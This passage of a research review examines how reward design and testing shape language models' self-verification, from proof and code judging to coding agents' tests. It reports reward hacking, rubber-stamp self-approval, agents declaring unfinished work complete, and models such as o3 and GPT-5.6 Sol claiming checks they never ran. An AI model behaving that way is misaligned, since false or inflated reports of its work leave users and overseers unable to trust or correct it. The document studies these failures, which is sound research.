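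The 0.2 limit prevents one kind of collapse. Without it, a score of 0.5 always earned half the maximum reward, whether or not the program was correct, and the model learned to give everything middling scores. A second collapse occurred when training included pairs in which both programs were wrong. The model began to write empty programs, which it could easily and correctly judge to be wrong. Singh and colleagues fixed this by using only pairs with at least one correct program.

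The baseline was ordinary training on eight programs per problem, so both methods generated eight responses in all. Joint training raised the accuracy of single programs by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. These gains are in first answers, so they require no extra calls at inference. The model also became better at choosing among its programs, but using that ability requires running the tournament, which takes more calls.

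Training on comparisons worked better than training on separate scores. On one version of LiveCodeBench, accuracy when choosing among 16 programs was 53.9% after training on comparisons and 47.4% after training on separate scores. Using programs from the current model also worked better than using a fixed set written before training. The experiments cover only one small model and one kind of task.

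### Judging proofs

A proof has no short answer that a program can compare with a key, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) started from human judgments. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. A verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the mathematician's.

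A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore used expert scores again to train a second judge to decide whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judge's rating. The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

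They then trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the model gives itself, and $m$ the rating of its assessment. If the response follows the required format, the reward is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and calls it perfect receives a reward of 0, but it receives 0.24 if it describes the flaws accurately. For a proof with minor gaps, the reward is 0.62 with an accurate assessment and at most 0.50 with a claim of perfection. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the model gets the highest reward by finding and fixing any flaws before it finishes.

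As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples. A program collected many independent reviews of each new proof and used further model calls to confirm the reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking. In quality checks, its scores agreed well with those of experts, but by then models were producing most of the scores treated as correct, with the experts' original scores as a reference point.

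On hard problems, the resulting model often recognized flaws in its proof but reached the 128,000-token limit before it could repair them, so Shao and colleagues let it continue in new calls. Allowing up to eight attempts raised average proof quality substantially. For the hardest problems, they began with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, or 4,096 reviews, and then generated up to 512 revised proofs per round for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that this method solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

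The model's first attempts also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, although the judge was the same verifier that had supplied its training reward. The results do not separate the effect of rewarding honest self-assessment from that of rewarding good proofs.

### Rewarding accurate doubt

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, rewarded a model for recognizing unreliable answers and for declining to give them. Ordinary outcome rewards don't reward either behavior. The model reasons to a draft answer, writes a short reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and then gives a final answer or says "I don't know". The draft is checked against an answer key, and the reflection earns 1 point if it judged the draft correctly and loses 1 if it didn't.

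The system samples 16 responses to each problem to decide whether to reward declining. It rewards declining if none of the responses is right and penalizes it if at least one is. This is an imperfect test of what the model can solve, because a model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will still fail all 16 times in 44% of cases.

The table shows how each reward affected Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K results. The last column gives the share of wrong drafts that the model labeled reliable in its reflection.

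| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Problems answered (%) | Wrong drafts endorsed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 84.6 | 84.8 | 99.8 | 28 |
| With accurate reflection | 85.2 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 19 |
| With justified declining | 84.3 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 20 |
| With both | 85.0 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 11 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the training did not make the model noticeably better at solving problems or correcting errors. But wrong answers fell from about 15 to 9 per 100 problems, mostly because the model declined to answer instead. That is a large improvement for a user who would act on a wrong answer.

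The model does all of this in one response, so inference needs extra tokens for the reflection but no second call. Accuracy fell to 80.4% with two nested rounds of reflection and correction, and to 77.9% with three. The model endorsed fewer wrong drafts with the added rounds, but it had become too ready to reject its own work.

### When a model learns to approve everything

The more common failure is the reverse, where a model approves whatever it writes. Pan and colleagues provide a useful test for this. If a model approves every answer, its verdicts are right exactly when its answers are, so its verdict accuracy equals its answer accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests. FABSVer, their method, has the model write an answer and a verdict in the same response.

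| Model | Training | Answers right (%) | Verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answers only | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | FABSVer | 26.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Answers only | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | FABSVer | 33.9 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers only | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FABSVer | 44.1 | 73.7 |

The models trained only on answers score almost the same as they would by approving every answer. FABSVer's verdicts are much better, but the smallest model's score is weaker evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones, because it gets 73.4% of its answers wrong and could score 73.4% by rejecting them all. The 7B model would score only 55.9% that way, so its 73.7% is stronger evidence of this ability.

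FABSVer checks each answer against an answer key. It gives 1 point for a right answer that the model approves, 0.5 for a right answer that it rejects, 0.25 for a wrong answer that it rejects and 0 for a wrong answer that it approves. Because the model writes its verdict in the same response as its answer, training took 51% to 71% as long as an earlier method that used a separate call. At inference, a developer can stop the response before the verdict to save tokens.

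These numbers favor approval. Approving an answer instead of rejecting it gains 0.5 points if the answer is right and loses 0.25 if it is wrong. In general, if a correct approval is worth $a$ and a correct rejection is worth $b$, a model that thinks its answer has a chance $c$ of being right does best to approve when

$$c > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

FABSVer's reward favors approving an answer whenever its chance of being correct is above one third, even if it is more likely wrong than right. Early in training, the models approved nearly everything, and their rewards for verdicts rose only because their answers improved. They learned to identify errors only when that improvement slowed.

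They could recover because their verdicts were still marked against an answer key. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) examines training without one. Its models had to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. Another model turned each prompt into a checklist. The model in training then wrote a response, judged whether the response met each item, and received a reward based on its own verdicts.

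After 400 training steps, the model's score on IFEval, an automatically graded test of instruction following, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. But its measured reward had risen, because it had learned to answer "yes" to almost every item.

Dash and colleagues give two reasons. The model tends to overrate the kinds of responses it usually writes, and a training update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient instead of making the responses better. In another experiment, they used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, which shared the model's biases but could not become more lenient. The score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it started. This suggests that the changing judge caused the collapse, while the shared biases were enough to prevent any gain.

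To fix this, they also train the model as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, but they use those responses only when repeated verdicts mostly agree. They collect several verdicts per item to make the reward less noisy, and they penalize "yes" verdicts on items where the verdicts were mixed and the response as a whole had failed.

With labeled examples, three verdicts per item and a strong penalty, the model scored 74.8%. A weaker penalty raised this to 75.6%, adding recent responses to 76.3%, and using eight verdicts to 77.0%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the remedy would prevent a collapse over 400 steps. The checks make training require more compute. The trained model answers normally, so any gain is in its first answers and requires no extra calls at inference.

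An independent judge worked much better. After 500 steps, the same starting model reached 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B, and 88.9% with the test's own grading program. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes a study in which outside labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

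Rewarding rejection too generously causes the opposite problem. In the formula above, if a correct rejection is worth three times as much as a correct approval, the model earns the most reward by rejecting any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that models called correct programs buggy when the payoffs were lopsided in this way. It also cites an experiment that rewarded correct true-or-false verdicts to reduce flattery. Afterward, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

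### Rewarding the steps

Process rewards are another possible remedy, because they can penalize a bad step even when the final answer is right. Palandye and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison on word problems in which training on final answers needed fewer labels but often produced flawed reasoning. Feedback on steps greatly reduced those errors. In logic, where a program can check many steps, *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports average gains of 6.39% and 5.00% over strong baselines for two model families.

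Most subjects have no such program, and a learned judge of steps can itself be wrong. One safeguard is to make the reward for reasoning steps depend on the final answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, which rewards good reasoning about code only when the program works. Another method, PRIME, learns to score steps from final-answer labels alone. According to the survey, such methods make the training signal more detailed, but its correctness still comes from the original labels.

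Training a model to judge final answers may also teach it to judge individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for correct verdicts on whole solutions and found that they became better at judging steps, probably because finding the faulty step helps a model reach the right verdict.

None of this guarantees that a check is useful enough to justify the tokens it uses. If the process reward is the share of steps that are right, a solution with nine right steps out of ten earns 0.90. Adding ten correct but useless rechecks doubles the number of steps and raises the reward to 19 out of 20, or 0.95. To discourage useless checks, a process reward must therefore include a penalty for tokens or give credit only for steps that improve the chance of a right answer.

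## Checking by agents in practical work

The experiments so far mostly used problems with short answers. An agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a file editor and a command line, does longer work. It repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes for hours. These tools let it test its work by running it. OpenAI, for example, says GPT-6 Astra can create a website and then run checks that its features work.

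### What a test adds to a review

Unlike self-review, running the code adds new information, because the result depends on what the program does rather than on the model's prediction. A test can therefore catch an error that the model would miss in every review.

The result also takes up tokens. Agent software usually sends the whole history back to the model with every call. If call 20 of a 47-call task produces a 1,000-token test log, the software resends that log with each of the 27 remaining calls, which adds about 27,000 input tokens. Providers often charge less for repeated input, but the log still fills the context window, and long contexts can lower accuracy, as described earlier.

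A test that the agent wrote itself may share the agent's mistake. If the agent misreads the crepe-paper problem, it will probably write a test that expects 300, and its wrong program will pass. Suppose an agent's code is right 70% of the time, right code passes the agent's tests 95% of the time, and the tests catch 90% of wrong programs. A pass then raises the chance that the code is right from 70% to 96%. But if 40% of the wrong programs come from a misreading that the tests share, those programs all pass. Even if the tests still catch 90% of the other wrong programs, a pass raises the chance to only 83%. Tests that people wrote before the agent started are less likely to share its mistakes.

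### The tests that coding agents write

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. Each model worked through a command line. The prompt recommended testing edge cases but let the model decide whether and how to do so. The benchmark's own tests then determined whether the model had solved the issue.

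| Model | Issues on which it wrote new test files (%) | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many issues as the leading model. It may still have checked its work, because the count leaves out the project's existing tests and quick command-line checks. The models also differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much the tests contributed.

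When agents wrote test files, they ran them more often on issues they failed to solve (6.45 times on average, compared with 4.82 on issues they solved). The most likely reason is that harder issues lead to more testing.

On solved issues where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests, those tests contained an average of about 20 statements that printed a value and 5 assertions, which check a condition and fail automatically if it isn't met. Prints outnumbered assertions for all five models that wrote enough tests to compare. A printed value exposes an error only if the model notices that the value is wrong, so much of this testing still relies on the model's own judgment. More than half of the assertions required an exact value. An agent can copy that value from the issue report, but if it works the value out itself, any misunderstanding it has can carry over into the test. Chen and colleagues did not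 measure how often this happened.

They tested the effect of changing the instructions by telling two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none, then comparing the results with the original runs on the same 500 issues.

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved, before and after | Change in input tokens (%) | Change in output tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359, 359 | +9.0 | +19.8 |
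| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371, 366 | −3.7 | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317, 304 | −49.0 | −43.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300, 291 | −32.9 | −14.0 |

None of the changes in issues solved is statistically significant. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so its test files may have helped a good deal or not at all. The changes in token use are much clearer, except for Gemini, which already wrote tests on most issues and began writing them on only another 36.8%.

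If writing tests really did enable Kimi to solve 13 more issues, each of those took about 12.6 million additional input tokens, compared with an average of about 1.1 million per solved issue with the original prompt. DeepSeek's figures are similar. With the tokens it saved by writing no tests, Kimi could have made a second attempt at nearly every issue. Chen and colleagues did not try this, and choosing between the two patches might itself require tests.

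The totals also don't show how many individual results changed. With the new instruction, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. These are not fix and flip rates, because each model ran only once per prompt and some results would have changed by chance. DeepSeek had a net loss of 21 issues among those where it stopped writing tests and a net gain of 12 among the rest. This hints that its tests helped, but the groups depend on what the model did in each run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests. Some of the paired runs also used different versions of the agent software.

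The study therefore gives little reason to require a new test file for every issue. It doesn't show that agents can do without testing, since the models told not to write test files could still run existing tests.

Agents can also approve work that a test would reject. The experiment in assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* used a company's own code. Agents received a finished refactor, which should reorganize code without changing its behavior, but the experimenters had removed one of the program's checks. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the check. When the refactor had only moved code, so that the old and new versions lined up, agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. On a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions and often declared the work complete.

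Length alone doesn't explain this, because agents also restored the check in only 2 of 17 sessions on a rewrite of 693 lines. On another rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule, they restored it in all 11 sessions. Agents may find an omission more easily when each old piece has a visible counterpart, though the experiment did not isolate this factor.

### Work without a marking program

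Much professional work has no equivalent of a test suite. The research group Epoch AI tried models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and people graded the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. A score is the share of those standards that the output meets, and only 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

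A second report in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

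That preference would probably lower the fix rate of self-review. But the study compared finished models without varying their training, so it does not identify training as the cause. A model might also rely on its first attempt because of its instructions, or because it cannot produce a better second one. The failure on every task also partly reflects task selection, since Epoch had earlier dropped a basic chart task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try.

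One case from the October round shows that new information is not enough if the model misinterprets it. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities and did not recognize them as evidence of a mistake in its own set-up.

Repeating a test until the result looks good also makes the result less informative. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better training method. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above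 the average even if the method does nothing.

In the transcripts, both models noted that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye consider this probable reward hacking, in which a model pursues the score instead of the goal behind it, but they can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person had to recheck every result, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

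### Reports of checks that never happened

A model can also report a check that it did not make. In 2025, the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run Python programs and defended the claim when users questioned it. Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than OpenAI's other models.

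Transluce suggested that rewards for correct answers could have encouraged o3 to bluff, and that o3 made up an account of what it had done because it could not see its reasoning from earlier turns. Transluce did not test either explanation. It observed the behavior only from outside, and the two groups of models differ in more than their rewards.

The theory of outcome rewards only partly supports the first explanation. A program that grades the final answer doesn't score claims about how the model reached it, so a false claim earns no extra reward. The incentive is stronger when a person or another model grades the whole response without seeing which tools ran, because that grader may give a higher score to an answer that reports careful checking.

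A reasoning trace can help show whether a model's false claim was deliberate or an honest mistake. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, difficult requests, such as carrying out a program's steps exactly as written and reporting the result. They report that the traces frequently revealed intentional deception. They argue that this behavior could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering. They also propose rival hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them.

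A newer case appears in OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). According to the news site Forkast, the report describes how GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, though the model had not done the work. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens or why.

Broader measures of honesty don't settle the matter either, because the two tests described here don't cover claims about checks. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, in that it more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions it had to answer from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Marking answers only as right or wrong favors that pattern, but the result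 alone doesn't show what caused it.

As a simple safeguard, developers can have an agent's software log every command and its result. If a model reports that the tests passed, a program can use the log to confirm that they ran. The log is less help when the model ran a narrow check and described it as thorough, because someone has to judge what the check covered.

### Effort settings and prompts

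Customers can influence how much a model checks, though mostly indirectly. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation describes a setting with up to five levels, from low to max, that affects reasoning, tool calls and the written answer. Anthropic writes that at higher levels the model "checks more of its work before answering". At lower levels it makes fewer tool calls, so a customer who lowers the setting to shorten the reasoning may also get fewer checks that use tools. Anthropic warns that at the lowest level, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, is more likely to stop early or skip a check in long agent prompts.

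The effort setting influences the model's behavior, but a separate cap limits its output tokens. Anthropic recommends a large cap at high effort. It suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at the top two levels and using the full 128,000 for agentic coding with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Raising the effort without raising the cap could cause the truncation described earlier. Anthropic also notes that higher effort uses up a customer's usage limit sooner in Claude's apps.

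Anthropic does not recommend the highest effort level for most work. Claude Fable 5.2 uses high effort by default, which already provides most of the gain in capability. The max level is slower and more expensive than the one below it, often for only a small gain. In its user guide, Anthropic also describes a model that reaches a correct answer, keeps verifying and changes it to a wrong one, which is a flip in this report's terms. Anthropic advises users who see this to lower the effort.

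Prompts can target checking more directly. For Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort, Anthropic suggests explicit checklists when a task has several sections. If the answers seem shallow, it recommends raising the effort, and adding an instruction to think carefully only when the effort has to stay low. The effect of any such instruction seems worth measuring, since GPT-5.2 followed the request to write tests on nearly every SWE-bench issue but solved no more issues than it did without the request.

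Anthropic gives no accuracy or token figures for the effort levels in its guidance and tells developers to compare them on their own tasks. Some published comparisons are between different models. The news article *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* reports, citing an Anthropic system card, that Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort beat earlier Claude models at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

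These figures show that a better model can do more with less effort or time, but not what one model gains from extra checking. Comparing effort levels on the same model would not isolate that gain either, because the effort setting also changes how much the model plans and explores.
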